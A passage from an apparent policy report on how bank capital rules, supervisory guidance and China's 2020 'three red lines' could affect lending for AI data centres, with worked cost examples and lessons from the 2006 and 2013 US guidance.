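| The hyperscaler guarantees repayment of the loan | The guaranteed amount counts as exposure to the hyperscaler |

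A loan to Hyperion would not count as exposure to Meta under some of these tests. Meta does not consolidate the joint venture and owns only 20 per cent of it. Its residual value guarantee probably would not shift a bank's exposure from the venture to Meta either, because it covers the value of the campus, not repayment of the loan. The revenue test is harder to avoid, since Meta's rent is the venture's main income.

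However, a bank need not apply the revenue test until its exposure to the vehicle or the hyperscaler exceeds 5 per cent of Tier 1 capital, or $15 billion in this example. Suppose the bank lends $10 billion to each of eight vehicles that rent to the same hyperscaler, which guarantees none of the loans. The bank would then have lent $80 billion against one company's rent, more than its $75 billion limit. But if it has lent less than $15 billion directly to the hyperscaler, no single exposure is large enough to require the test. The Fed can order the bank to add the loans together, but only after giving it notice and an opportunity for a hearing.

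The rule is stricter when a bank invests in a vehicle's debt, for example by buying its bonds, because the 5 per cent condition does not apply. If another company has a contractual duty to support the vehicle, the bank must count the investment as exposure to that company too, up to the amount of the promised support.

A bank can subtract collateral from its exposure only if the collateral is cash, gold, publicly traded shares or certain bonds, so a claim on the chips or a mortgage on the campus does not reduce the amount counted against the limit.

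### Sharing the loan and transferring the risk

A bank would rarely keep a $10 billion loan to itself. If it promised the money before finding partners, it would have to count the full $10 billion toward its lending limit even before the developer drew any of it. If ten banks then took equal shares, each would count $1 billion. Syndication therefore leaves each bank further from its limit than if it made the whole loan alone, without reducing the size of the loan.

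Risk transfers can also reduce the counted exposure. If an insurer guarantees $4 billion of the $10 billion loan, the bank counts $6 billion against the vehicle and $4 billion against the insurer. If investors deposit cash with the bank to cover losses on the loan, the bank subtracts the cash from its counted exposure.

In many significant risk transfers, investors cover the first losses on a whole pool of loans. The American rule recognises a credit derivative only if it covers a single borrower or a standard index that is not divided into layers of risk. A bank that used a derivative to protect a mixed pool might therefore need less capital but still have the same exposure to each borrower counted towards its lending limits.

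A $10 billion pool of loans with a risk weight of 100 per cent requires $1 billion of capital at a 10 per cent ratio. If investors cover the first $1.25 billion of losses, and the remaining $8.75 billion has a risk weight of 20 per cent, the requirement falls to $175 million. If regulators raise the capital charge, the investors' fee becomes better value for the bank.

Banks can avoid a higher charge this way only if investors are willing to take the risk. The Bank of England warned in July 2026 that banks might be unable to renew these deals in a crisis, because the market is small and relies on a limited group of investors. It also pointed out that the risk can return to banks that lend to those investors. A capital charge would therefore restrain lending most when investors were already nervous about AI debt, as they were by October 2026.

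### What extra capital costs

Extra capital makes a loan more expensive for the bank because it replaces cheaper debt. The added cost, as a share of the loan, is roughly:

added annual cost = risk weight × added capital ratio × (cost of equity − cost of debt)

The figures below assume that shareholders require a 12 per cent return, that debt costs the bank 5 per cent, and that the borrower pays the whole difference. If the risk weight changes instead of the ratio, the added capital is the change in the weight multiplied by the ratio.

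| Change in the rules | Added capital | Added cost per year | Share of the $10 billion loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ratio rises by 2.5 points, with a 100% risk weight | $250 million | $17.5 million | 0.175% |
| Risk weight rises from 100% to 150%, with a 10% capital ratio | $500 million | $35 million | 0.35% |
| Both changes together | $875 million | $61 million | 0.61% |

Taxes could raise the cost. Companies can deduct interest from taxable profit but not the returns they pay shareholders. At the American federal rate of 21 per cent, a bank must therefore earn about 15.2 per cent before tax to give shareholders 12 per cent, and the first change in the table would cost about $25.5 million. But a bank with more capital is safer, so its shareholders may accept a lower return. A bank with capital to spare may not raise its price at all.

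These are small sums for a data centre. At 7 per cent, about midway between the rates on Meta's Hyperion and El Paso debt, the hypothetical loan costs $700 million a year in interest, and the higher risk weight adds 5 per cent to that. Meta accepted a rate almost a percentage point higher for El Paso than for Hyperion, a difference that would cost $95 million a year on a loan this size.

The charge is even smaller relative to the cost of the chips. If the campus's $28 billion of computing equipment lasts four years, it loses about $7 billion of value a year. The $35 million that the higher risk weight adds is 0.5 per cent of that. A hyperscaler that can afford to replace its chips every four years is unlikely to abandon a campus over the bank's capital costs.

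A developer without a strong tenant is less able to absorb the cost of a capital charge, but private lenders already lend to AI companies at about six percentage points above the benchmark rate. An extra third of a point could stop a barely profitable project, but so could a slight fall in rents or a few months' delay.

A regulator would have to raise the loan's risk weight from 100 per cent to nearly 390 per cent to add two percentage points to its cost. In 2022 the Basel Committee set an even higher weight, 1,250 per cent, for Bitcoin and similar crypto-assets. At that weight, a bank with an 8 per cent capital requirement has to fund the assets entirely with capital. A regulator could justify such a high weight much more easily for an asset that generates no income than for a data centre that Microsoft had agreed to rent.

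A harsh stress test could have a similar effect. In the severe example in the previous section, a data centre loan required 30 percentage points more capital than a loan with no projected loss. Under the same cost-of-capital assumptions, this would add 2.1 percentage points, or $210 million a year, to the price of the hypothetical loan.

Charges on banks also affect private lenders that borrow from them. Banks had committed $2.6 trillion in credit to other financial firms by the end of 2025, according to the Federal Reserve's *Leverage in the Financial Sector*. About a quarter of that was to private equity, private credit and business development companies. If a private credit fund made the $10 billion loan and borrowed half the money from a bank, a 0.35 per cent charge on the bank's loan would add only 0.175 per cent of the full $10 billion to the fund's cost. The effect might be smaller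 in practice, since bank loans to funds often have other protection against losses.

### How this compares with a rise in interest rates

Central banks usually change interest rates by a quarter of a percentage point at a time. Most bank construction loans have floating rates, so a quarter-point increase would add $25 million a year to the cost of the $10 billion loan. This is more than the cost of 2.5 extra points of capital and slightly less than the cost of raising the risk weight to 150 per cent.

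Large interest rate rises did not prevent a boom in AI investment. The Fed raised its main rate by 5.25 percentage points between March 2022 and July 2023, an increase 15 times as large as the 0.35 per cent capital charge. This would add $525 million a year to the cost of a floating-rate loan of this size. Companies still issued $130 billion of debt for advanced computing in 2023, and much more afterwards, though investment might have grown faster if rates had stayed low.

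The Bank of England reported in November 2026 that government bond yields were near two-decade highs in several advanced economies. According to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank thinks AI companies' demand for money may be pushing up interest rates around the world, which makes borrowing more expensive for governments and households too.

A capital charge on data centre loans would spare those other borrowers, which is its main advantage over a rate rise. But it would not apply to bonds, whereas a rate rise would affect every new issue. The Bank estimated that hyperscalers' AI-related bond sales would exceed $305 billion in 2026.

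### Higher risk weights for construction loans

American banks already apply a risk weight of 150 per cent to some commercial construction loans. Regulators introduced this weight in 2015 because developers often depend on future rent or a sale to repay, and banks lose heavily if the building stands unfinished or empty.

Most well-funded projects can avoid the higher risk weight. Under a 2018 law, a loan is exempt if the developer contributes at least 15 per cent of the property's expected value on completion, leaves that money in the project, and keeps the loan within supervisors' guidelines, generally 80 per cent of the value for commercial construction. If the hypothetical campus is worth the $13 billion it costs, the developer has contributed 23 per cent and borrowed 77 per cent, so the loan keeps a 100 per cent weight. A developer that contributed only $1.5 billion would not qualify.

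The Basel standard is stricter in one respect, because it gives loans for commercial construction a risk weight of 150 per cent even if the developer has put in a lot of money. The EU has adopted this approach, and Britain plans to do so in January 2027. But a bank may classify a loan to a data centre vehicle as project finance, which has a weight of 130 per cent during construction. Many large European and British banks also use their own models to calculate risk weights, within limits that regulators set.

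A construction weight applies only while the campus is being built. If construction takes three years and the banks lend the full $10 billion from the start, a 150 per cent weight costs $105 million in total, or about a quarter of one per cent of the $41 billion cost of the campus and its equipment. The weight does not apply to loans for chips, or to ordinary corporate loans that a hyperscaler spends on construction.

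### Buffers for credit booms and for single industries

The countercyclical buffer is extra capital that banks build up when credit is growing quickly and can use in a crisis. It normally ranges from zero to 2.5 per cent of risk-weighted assets. In July 2026 Britain kept its rate at 2 per cent, the level the Bank of England regards as neutral. The United States has never raised its rate above zero.

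The rate depends on where the borrower is. A British bank that lends to a data centre in Texas applies the American rate to that loan, so a higher British buffer would have little effect on the American buildout. If the Fed set its buffer at 2.5 per cent, the hypothetical loan would cost an extra $17.5 million a year, as in the first row of the table above. But a bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets in America would need $25 billion more capital, and it might pass the cost on to small businesses and house buyers as well.

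Sectoral buffers avoid this by covering only one kind of lending. Switzerland has applied one to mortgages on Swiss homes, and EU law lets national authorities set them for particular groups of loans. In 2023 France replaced its 5 per cent cap with a 3 per cent buffer on its largest banks' biggest exposures to heavily indebted French companies. A 3 per cent buffer on the hypothetical loan would cost $21 million a year.

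The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee can raise capital requirements for lending on homes, for commercial property and to other financial firms. It could probably treat a construction loan for a data centre as commercial property lending, but not an ordinary loan to a cloud company. American regulators have no sectoral buffer and would have to change the risk weights instead, after a public consultation. The American rules matter more than the European powers because much of the frontier buildout is in the United States.

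### Insurers and private ratings

Life insurers are natural buyers of long-term data centre debt because they owe their customers money over decades. American life insurers had $11.2 trillion of assets at the end of 2025, and the Federal Reserve found that over the past decade they had steadily bought more investments that were risky and hard to sell.

Insurers' capital requirements depend heavily on credit ratings. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which American state regulators set common standards, applies a basic charge of about 0.7 per cent to a bond rated A+, 1.5 per cent to one rated BBB, and 4.5 per cent to one rated BB. An insurer with $1 billion of Hyperion's A+ notes would face a basic charge of about $7 million. A bank would need $100 million of capital for a loan of the same size, assuming a 100 per cent risk weight and a 10 per cent capital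 ratio.

The comparison exaggerates the difference, because insurers usually hold several times their minimum capital and their final requirement depends on the rest of their investments. Still, regulators who raised capital charges only for banks would target lenders that already hold much more capital against this kind of debt than insurers do.

The insurers' charges are only as reliable as the ratings they are based on. Many private loans have a private rating, which the agency gives to the borrower, investors and regulators but does not publish. The Bank of England noted in December 2025 that smaller agencies had been producing more of these ratings, including for American insurers, and that competition could encourage agencies to give generous ratings to win business. An earlier NAIC staff review of about 100 privately rated investments found that the ratings averaged nearly three notches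 higher than the staff's own assessments.

The sample was small, and the staff may have been too strict. But a difference of three notches can triple an insurer's basic charge. If an insurer had to treat a BBB investment as BB, the charge on $1 billion of debt would rise from $15 million to $45 million, which would cost 0.21 per cent a year under the earlier assumptions about equity and debt. An insurer that holds several times the minimum capital might need a much larger increase. Since 2026, NAIC staff have been able to challenge ratings at least three notches above their own assessment.

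Stricter treatment of private ratings would be easier to defend than a special charge on AI, because it would correct a possible error in measuring risk. It would also affect weaker data centre borrowers more than hyperscalers, whose debt usually has ratings from well-known agencies.

British policy has moved towards encouraging insurers to invest. The Bank of England supported changes to insurance rules meant to help the industry meet its commitment to invest £100 billion in productive British assets over ten years. These assets could include a data centre with a long lease.

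### How British and American capital rules changed in 2025 and 2026

Regulators in both countries have been reducing banks' capital requirements during the AI boom. In December 2025 the Bank of England lowered its benchmark for the banking system's Tier 1 capital requirements from about 14 per cent to 13 per cent of risk-weighted assets. It explained that banks' average risk weights had fallen, some banks had become less important to the system, and risk measurement had improved. According to The Standard's *Bank of England sees greater financial risks from AI and lending*, this was the first reduction in British banks' capital requirements since the 2008 crisis.

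On 26 November 2026, the Bank proposed cutting major banks' Tier 1 requirements by about half a percentage point, in line with the new benchmark. *Bank of England Proposes Cut to U.K. Bank Capital Requirements* (Dow Jones, 2026) reported that the Bank also warned against cutting much further, because banks with less capital could lose investors' confidence sooner when they made losses.

American regulators published three proposals on 19 March 2026. The proposals would revise the standard risk weights, complete the post-2008 Basel reforms for the largest banks, and change the capital surcharge on the most important ones, according to Covington's *Banking Agencies Propose Wide-Ranging Capital Reforms* (2026). Banks with at least $700 billion of assets would calculate their capital requirements one way instead of two, according to Orrick's *Federal banking regulators propose updates to modernize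 regulatory capital framework* (2026).

Bloomberg Government's *US Regulators Unveil Plans to Ease Big Bank Capital Rules* (2026) reported that the plans could free billions of dollars for lending, share buybacks and dividends. The Chinese financial site 中财网 reported that they would cut banks' capital requirements by about 5 per cent, whereas an earlier version could have raised them by 20 per cent. On 1 December Michelle Bowman told Congress that she expected the Fed to approve the final rules by the end of the year, according to the Reuters report *Bowman* (Schroeder, 2026).

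American regulators have also eased a leverage rule, which requires banks to hold capital in proportion to their total assets, however safe those assets are. Banks have responded by buying more government bonds, according to *Bowman says eSLR reform has boosted bond market function* (Campbell, 2026). This suggests that looser rules do not automatically increase lending to companies, including AI companies.

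A cut of half a percentage point in required capital would save only $3.5 million a year on the hypothetical loan, but it could have a larger effect on how much a bank can lend. It would free $2.5 billion of capital at a bank with $500 billion of risk-weighted assets, enough to support $25 billion of new loans at a 10 per cent capital ratio. The bank could lend that money to data centre developers or to anyone else, or return the capital to its shareholders.

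A regulator could lower general capital requirements and still raise the charge on data centre loans. It would need evidence that existing risk weights understate losses on these loans in particular. Banks could reply that the regulator had just judged them strong enough to hold less capital, and that other lenders held much of the riskiest AI debt.

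## American guidance on property loans in 2006 and leveraged loans in 2013

Supervisors who want banks to make fewer loans of one kind can issue guidance instead of changing the formal capital rules. A bank that departs from the guidance breaks no law, but it may face closer inspection, a worse supervisory rating or a demand for more capital. American regulators tried this with commercial property loans in 2006 and with loans to heavily indebted companies in 2013. Both attempts changed what banks did, but after the 2013 guidance much of the lending moved to firms the regulators did not supervise.

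### The property thresholds of 2006

By 2006 many small American banks depended heavily on commercial property loans. At banks with assets of $100 million to $1 billion, these loans had grown from 156 per cent of capital in 1993 to 318 per cent, according to the Federal Register's *Concentrations in Commercial Real Estate Lending, Sound Risk Management Practices* (2006). The Federal Reserve and two other federal bank regulators worried that a property slump could cause heavy losses, as earlier slumps had. They proposed guidance in January 2006 and issued the final version in December.

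A bank could expect extra scrutiny if it met either of two criteria:

- Its loans for construction and land were at least 100 per cent of its capital.
- Its commercial property loans of all kinds were at least 300 per cent of its capital and had grown by at least 50 per cent in three years.

A bank with $100 million of capital would therefore meet the first threshold at $100 million of construction loans, and the second at $300 million of property loans if it had held no more than $200 million three years earlier. It could keep lending, but it had to show that it understood the risk, had set internal limits and had enough capital to survive a slump.

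The regulators received more than 4,400 letters about the proposal, and the vast majority opposed it. Community banks called property lending their "bread and butter" and argued that they could not compete with large banks in most other markets. They said that if they had to cut back, they would turn to riskier loans. Other critics argued that banks had learned from the losses of the 1980s, that a threshold of 400 to 600 per cent would be more suitable, and that forcing banks to retreat from property could cause a downturn. The National Association of Realtors called the final version overly prescriptive and the property industry "strong and vital", according to FloorDaily's *NAR Concerned Over Commercial Lending Guidance* (2006).

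Many banks also feared that examiners would treat the thresholds as caps. The regulators responded that the guidance set no limits, and they added the condition about growth. In *Assessing Targeted Macroprudential Financial Regulation*, Bassett and Marsh (2014) calculated that only 17 per cent of the banks above the 300 per cent level had grown slowly enough to benefit from this condition. Examiners did often apply the thresholds as strict caps, according to a 2011 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

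### What happened to property lending

The 2006 guidance arrived near the end of the boom. Banks' construction lending had grown by nearly 30 per cent in 2005. At their worst in 2009 and 2010, construction lending was shrinking at an annual rate of more than 30 per cent and commercial property lending as a whole at 10 per cent. The financial crisis would have caused much of this fall even without the guidance.

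Bassett and Marsh, two Federal Reserve economists, tried to separate the effect of the guidance from that of the crisis. They used quarterly reports from 2,837 banks between 1991 and 2011 to compare property lending at banks above and below the 300 per cent level, before and after the guidance. They adjusted for each bank's bad loans and profits, for economic conditions in the states where it had branches, and for the losses its local competitors were about to report. If the crisis alone explained the slowdown, the difference between the two groups should not have changed much after these adjustments.

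After the final guidance in December 2006, property lending at banks above the threshold grew about 8 percentage points a year more slowly than at other banks. Heavily concentrated banks had already tended to grow more slowly, so the guidance did not cause all of this difference. The additional slowdown after the guidance, about 4.6 points a year, is a better estimate of its effect.

The order in which banks reacted also suggests that the guidance mattered. Banks with property loans above 400 per cent of capital slowed their lending while the guidance was still a proposal. Banks closer to the threshold waited for the final version, perhaps hoping the regulators would raise the threshold.

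The results for construction loans are less clear. During the consultation in 2006, these loans grew about 10 percentage points a year more slowly at banks above the construction threshold than at other banks. Bassett and Marsh found no separate effect after the guidance became final, possibly because the market collapsed so quickly that all banks cut back. This weakens the precedent for data centres, since a bank's first loan to a new campus is usually a construction loan.

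The guidance also affected borrowers whom the regulators had not targeted. After it became final, ordinary business lending by banks above the property threshold grew about 0.7 percentage points a quarter more slowly. The effect was strongest in 2010 and 2011, when the economy had not yet recovered. Those banks seem to have moved towards consumer loans instead, although that result disappeared in one of Bassett and Marsh's checks.

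The study is good evidence that guidance changes which banks lend, but it cannot show how many fewer buildings went up, because it compares banks above the threshold with banks below it. If a developer lost a loan from a bank above the threshold and got one from a bank below it, the comparison would show a large effect even though the developer still built.

The guidance did not hold property lending down permanently. By the third quarter of 2015, the number of banks with high concentrations of commercial property loans was rising again, and that December regulators reminded banks that the guidance still applied (Tor and Iyer, 2015, *As more banks exceed concentration guidance, regulators issue warning on CRE growth*).

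### Which banks failed

The thresholds were good at identifying banks in danger. *An Analysis of the Impact of the Commercial Real Estate Concentration Guidance* (Friend, Glenos and Nichols, 2013) followed 7,379 commercial banks from March 2007 to September 2011. The groups in the table overlap.

| Bank's position in March 2007 | Number of banks | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Met neither criterion | 3,755 | 0.5% |
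| Construction loans at least 100% of capital | 1,909 | 13.0% |
| All property loans at least 300% of capital, with 50% growth in three years | 890 | 20.6% |
| Met both criteria | 772 | 22.9% |
| Met the second criterion only | 118 | 5.1% |

Construction loans caused most of the harm. Of the banks whose construction loans exceeded four times their capital, 46 per cent failed. Friend and colleagues estimated that banks above the guidance's threshold for construction loans caused about 80 per cent of the losses to the federal deposit insurance fund between 2007 and 2011.

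These figures do not show that the guidance saved any banks. Friend and colleagues did not formally test its effect. The 772 banks that met both criteria did so more than three months after the guidance became final, and by then they had made many of the loans that would ruin them. Banks also commit money to a construction project in advance and pay it out as the work proceeds, so a bank's construction loans can keep growing for some time after it stops approving new projects.

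Guidance on data centre loans would face the same delay. Many developers have already signed leases and taken out loans, so new guidance would mainly affect later campuses. By October 2026 some lenders were limiting their AI lending, and guidance issued then might have deepened a downturn that had started without it.

The 2006 thresholds themselves would do little to restrain data centre lending. Data centre loans would count towards them if the developer repays from a tenant's rent, but a bank with $300 billion of capital could make 29 construction loans of $10 billion each without reaching the first threshold. Regulators designed the thresholds with small and medium-sized banks in mind, whereas large banks arrange most data centre loans.

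A threshold of 10 per cent of capital would stop the same bank from making more than two such loans without extra scrutiny. But the regulators would have to justify that number. In 2006 they could point to several property cycles and the bank failures that followed, but no comparable record exists for data centres.

### The six-times marker of 2013

A leveraged loan is a loan to a company that already owes a lot relative to its earnings, often because a private equity fund bought it with borrowed money. In March 2013 the same three regulators issued guidance on these loans. In its best-known passage, they warned that total debt of more than six times a company's yearly earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation would raise concerns in most industries.

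A company that earns $100 million a year and owes $700 million is above the marker. At 8 per cent interest it pays $56 million a year, which leaves $44 million for taxes, new equipment and repaying the debt. The regulators also wanted evidence that a borrower could repay a large part of its debt within five to seven years. They applied the guidance to loans that banks arranged to sell as well as those they kept, because a bank can be left holding a loan if investors lose interest before the sale.

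Banks did not change their lending much at first. Kim, Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Macroprudential policy and the revolving door of risk*, found that the 2013 guidance mainly affected large, closely supervised banks, and only after regulators clarified it. They did so in November 2014 by answering banks' questions about which loans counted and how examiners would assess them. Banks seem to have cared more about their next examination than about the text of the guidance.

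The 2013 guidance also had a legal weakness. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, agencies must send a rule to Congress before it takes effect, and Congress can overturn it by simple majorities in both chambers if the president agrees. The regulators had not sent the guidance to Congress. Senator Pat Toomey asked the Government Accountability Office whether the guidance was a rule, and in October 2017 the office concluded that it was. Congress never voted on the guidance, but in 2018 it used the same procedure to overturn guidance on car loans.

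After the GAO's finding, regulators relaxed their approach. In early 2018 Joseph Otting, then head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, said banks could make loans outside the guidance if they did so safely. In 2021 the regulators adopted formal rules under which examiners cannot criticise a bank simply for not following guidance.

In December 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation withdrew both the 2013 guidance and the 2014 clarification. The agencies thought the guidance was too restrictive and had pushed lending outside the banking system. They replaced it with general principles that let each bank decide what counts as a leveraged loan, how much risk to accept and how to check that borrowers can repay. The principles contain no six-times marker. The Federal Reserve did not join the announcement.

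A numerical marker for data centre loans could well count as a rule too. Regulators could avoid a later challenge by consulting the public on the marker and sending it to Congress from the start, but they would lose much of the speed that makes guidance attractive. Technology companies would also get an early chance to lobby against it.

Choosing the debt multiple that raises concern would also be difficult. Beignet, the vehicle that borrowed for Meta's Hyperion campus, owes about nine times Meta's expected yearly rent, although its notes are rated A+. Meta's own long-term debt in March 2026 was less than two quarters of its operating cash flow. Beignet would exceed a multiple of six, but Meta, whose rent repays the debt, would not.

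### Where the leveraged loans went

After large banks pulled back, non-bank lenders made many of the loans instead, so borrowers who lost a bank loan did not necessarily go without funding. Non-banks' leveraged lending nearly doubled from its level before the guidance, according to Mondaq's *Federal Reserve Bank Report Examines the Effects of US Leveraged Lending Guidance*, a law firm's summary of research by Kim and colleagues.

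The researchers did not find that non-banks had laxer lending policies than banks. They did find that non-banks borrowed more from banks after the guidance, possibly to finance their growing business. If so, banks stopped lending to indebted companies directly and lent to them through non-banks instead. Mondaq reported that the guidance had not reduced risk in the banking sector overall.

Kim, Plosser and Santos, in *Did the Supervisory Guidance on Leveraged Lending Work?*, suggest a more general reason for this. A policy that covers the whole banking system is more likely to provoke a large reaction than the supervision of a single bank. Another bank can take the customers of one that withdraws, but if all the large banks withdraw together, they leave a market big enough to attract new kinds of lender.

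Non-banks could not replace banks completely. They made more loans but not larger ones, which suggests they had reached a limit on what they could lend to one borrower. Such a limit would help a regulator restrain data centre lending, because the loans are so large, but it has probably risen a great deal since 2014. PIMCO alone bought about $18 billion of Hyperion's debt.

The move also made the remaining risk harder to supervise. By 2019 regulators were again worried about corporate debt, but non-banks held most of the risk and it was unclear which agency should act, according to American Banker's *6 policy responses to leveraged lending fears*. Otting said banks themselves had "really kind of stayed on the rails".

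### How banks lend to private credit funds

Many private credit funds add to their investors' money by borrowing from banks, through fixed-term loans or credit lines. Lending to non-bank financial firms has been the fastest-growing category of bank lending over the past decade, according to *When Regulation Reshapes Markets* (Bowman, 2026).

Private credit funds can defeat a restriction on bank lending by replacing the lost loans, partly with money borrowed from banks. For example, supervisors might persuade banks to stop making $10 billion of data centre loans. If private credit funds replaced $8 billion of them and borrowed half of that from banks, developers would lose only $2 billion of loans, and banks would still have $4 billion at stake.

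The banks also need much less capital. At a risk weight of 100 per cent and a capital ratio of 10 per cent, the original loans required $1 billion of capital. A bank's loan to a fund can have a risk weight as low as 20 per cent if other investors bear the first losses. At that weight, $4 billion of lending requires $80 million. Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, calls this "a perverse incentive", because the rules can favour lending to a fund over lending to a creditworthy company.

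A good reason for a lower charge is that the funds' investors absorb losses before the banks do. In the example, they would absorb the first $4 billion, so the data centre loans would have to lose half their value before the banks lost anything. Bowman thinks default and loss rates would have to be abnormally high to endanger banks. This is more reassuring for a fund that lends to hundreds of unrelated businesses than for one whose borrowers all depend on the same few hyperscalers.

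Credit lines are a separate danger because funds tend to draw on them all at once in a crisis. A bank could then run short of cash for a time, even if the funds eventually repay it in full.

Supervisors know little about these loans. American banks report lending to hedge funds, private equity funds, private credit funds, business development companies and special-purpose vehicles under a single industry code. The Fed plans to make the largest banks report the assets, income and debt levels of the non-bank financial firms they lend to.

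This would help examiners judge whether a fund had borrowed too much, but it would not show how much the fund had lent to data centres. A regulator would also need that figure to prevent leakage. If data centres made up 40 per cent of a fund's loans, the regulator could count 40 per cent of a bank's loan to the fund as data centre lending. The fund could still replace its bank loan with money from insurers or bond investors.

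### Did strict bank rules create private credit?

The bank share of American corporate lending fell from 48 per cent in 2015 to 29 per cent in 2025. Bowman argues that regulation was largely responsible. In her view, the reforms after 2008 made banks safer, but some requirements became excessive for the risk involved, so banks raised their prices or gave up some corporate lending, and non-banks took over the business.

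Her remedy is to make bank lending cheaper. The capital proposals of March 2026 would generally cut the risk weight from 100 to 65 per cent on loans to companies that a bank considers investment grade. Under the previous section's assumptions about the cost of capital, this would save about $24.5 million a year on a $10 billion loan to a hyperscaler.

The leveraged lending episode supports Bowman's view that tighter bank rules move lending elsewhere, but it cannot explain all of the growth in private credit. Bowman puts private credit at only about 10 per cent of American corporate borrowing, so other sources of credit probably account for much of the 19-point fall in the banks' share, though the two figures may be based on different totals.

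Funds also have advantages that do not depend on bank rules, such as speed, flexible terms and patient investors. They mostly lend to riskier borrowers. Business development companies charge at least four percentage points above the benchmark rate on most of their loans, while large banks charge two points or less on most of theirs.

Michael Barr, another Fed governor, drew the opposite conclusion about policy in a June 2026 speech, *Deregulating in a Financial Boom* (Barr 2026). He argued that the growth of non-banks is a reason to keep bank rules strong. Banks lend to non-banks and own some of the same assets. If a fund has to sell its investments at low prices in a crisis, the banks' holdings lose value too, and a bank with more capital can absorb the loss and keep lending.

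Barr also warned that loosening bank rules to help banks compete could lead non-banks to take more risk. He did not describe the process in detail, but if banks cut their prices and won back the safest borrowers, a fund that had promised investors a 10 per cent return might lend to weaker companies or borrow more to keep that promise. Strong bank rules would help curb non-bank risk by preventing this competition.

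This claim is narrower than saying that strict bank rules make non-banks safe. Barr does not deny that lending moves to non-banks, and his answer is to "regulate unsafe practices at nonbanks more". In a May interview he said that direct links between banks and private credit did not yet look "super worrisome", according to Bloomberg's *Private Credit Could Spark Psychological Contagion, Barr Warns* (2026). He was more concerned about insurers' ties to private lenders, and about investors who see losses in private credit and lose confidence in other kinds of lending.

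Barr has the stronger case on financial stability, since banks could compete for more loans and still be too weak to survive losses on them. But his approach would do little to slow construction unless someone regulated the non-banks. The Fed has little direct power over private credit funds, and strong bank rules alone would leave them free to finance data centres.

### What decides leakage for AI borrowers

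Leakage depends on who else can lend, whether banks fund those lenders, and whether the borrower can sell bonds. The property developers of 2006 had few alternatives once the crisis began, because other banks were cutting back, investors had stopped buying new securities backed by commercial mortgages, and local developers were too small to issue bonds. The indebted companies of 2014 had many alternatives, because investors wanted higher returns and non-bank lenders were growing.

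A hyperscaler is in a much stronger position than either, because bond investors around the world will lend to it directly. Many of these investors are insurers, pension funds and mutual funds that do not depend on bank loans, so supervisors could do little to restrain them by pressing banks. If every large American bank stopped lending to Microsoft for data centres, Microsoft would probably sell more bonds or spend more of its own cash.

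For a data centre developer seeking to borrow, the tenant matters most. A developer with a hyperscaler on a long lease can borrow from almost anyone who trusts the hyperscaler to pay. Hyperion's vehicle sold its notes to large investors years before the campus was due to open, without first taking out an ordinary bank construction loan. Guidance aimed at banks would probably push more developers towards this kind of deal. This might delay some projects, because a vehicle that sells all its bonds at the start pays interest on money it has not yet used, whereas a bank can lend in stages as construction proceeds.

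A developer without a tenant looks more like the borrowers of 2006. It has no rent to offer bond investors, so it needs a lender who will accept the risk that the building stands empty. A private credit fund might accept that risk and charge more for it, but the fund may itself need a bank loan to finance the deal. Supervisors could stop some of these projects by restricting both banks' construction loans and their loans to such funds. A hyperscaler that wanted the site could still rescue a project by signing a lease.

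Neoclouds fall between these cases. They already borrow heavily from private lenders and sell junk bonds, so restrictions on direct bank loans would affect only part of their funding. But some of their lenders borrow from banks themselves, and junk-bond investors can suddenly stop buying. In a confident market, other sources would probably replace most of the lost lending. With yields on AI debt as high as they were by October 2026, a neocloud might not find replacement funding it could afford.

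A neocloud may also get help from its supplier. Nvidia's backing, for example, makes lenders more willing to finance CoreWeave. A chip maker with enough cash could lend to its customers itself, and bank supervisors would have no authority to stop it.

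## China's borrowing limits for property developers from 2020

In August 2020 China required property developers to keep their debts within set ratios, whoever had lent them the money. The American guidance applied to lenders, so a borrower whom the banks turned away could look for money elsewhere. In December Chinese regulators also capped the share of each bank's lending that could go to property. Housing starts eventually fell by more than 60 per cent, and the limits on developers helped set off a debt crisis from which the industry had not recovered in 2026.

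### The three red lines

The central bank and the housing ministry announced the policy at a meeting with twelve large developers, which according to *China debt crackdown*, a Reuters report, had sold 28 per cent of the country's homes so far that year. They set three conditions, which became known as the "three red lines":

- **Liabilities:** no more than 70 per cent of assets, leaving out money that buyers had paid in advance.
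- **Net debt:** borrowing minus cash, no more than the company's equity.
- **Cash:** at least as much as the debt due within a year.

The more lines a developer crossed, the less it could add to its interest-bearing debt each year. The caps in the table below come from *Trade Credit Transmission of Financial Shocks* (Su, Wang and Yao, 2026). The last column comes from *The Spillover Effects of Real Estate* (Chen, Du and Ma, 2024), which sorted 209 listed developers using their mid-2020 accounts.

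| Lines crossed | Category | Most that debt could grow in a year | Listed developers in the category |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Green | 15% | 12 |
| One | Yellow | 10% | 84 |
| Two | Orange | 5% | 36 |
| Three | Red | 0% | 77 |

Almost every developer therefore failed at least one of the three conditions at the start, usually the one for cash, which 94 per cent failed. The caps applied to the twelve pilot companies from September 2020 and to the wider industry from January 2021. Developers had until the end of 2023 to meet all three conditions.

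Caixin's *Regulators’ Three Red Lines on Debt Spur Property Developers to Curb Leverage* (2020) described many developers cutting their debt ratios before the rules applied to them. Most executives were positive in public, but one at a midsize Shenzhen developer predicted "the death of a large number of small and midsize property developers", according to Caixin's *Developers Face New Debt Limits as Property Crackdown Continues* (2020).

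### A developer that crosses two lines

A hypothetical developer has 100 billion yuan of assets (roughly $15 billion), of which 15 billion is cash and the rest is land and buildings. Buyers have paid it 20 billion in advance for flats it has not finished. It has borrowed 30 billion, 20 billion of which is due within a year, and owes suppliers and others 32 billion. That leaves 18 billion of equity.

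Excluding the buyers' money, the developer has liabilities of 62 billion yuan and assets of 80 billion, a ratio of 77.5 per cent, so it crosses the liabilities line. Its net debt is 15 billion, or 83 per cent of its equity, which is within the limit. Its cash covers only three quarters of the debt due within a year, so it also crosses the cash line.

If the developer crosses two lines, it can increase its borrowing by at most 5 per cent a year, or 1.5 billion yuan. At an interest rate of 8 per cent, it owes 2.4 billion a year in interest. It can no longer borrow enough to pay that interest, so the remaining 0.9 billion and the money for any land it buys must come from sales.

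The developer can also easily make itself look healthier by paying suppliers late. If it puts off 5 billion yuan of bills, its cash rises to 20 billion and it no longer crosses the cash line. Its borrowing cap then doubles to 10 per cent, although it owes more in total than if it had paid on time.

### Limits on the banks

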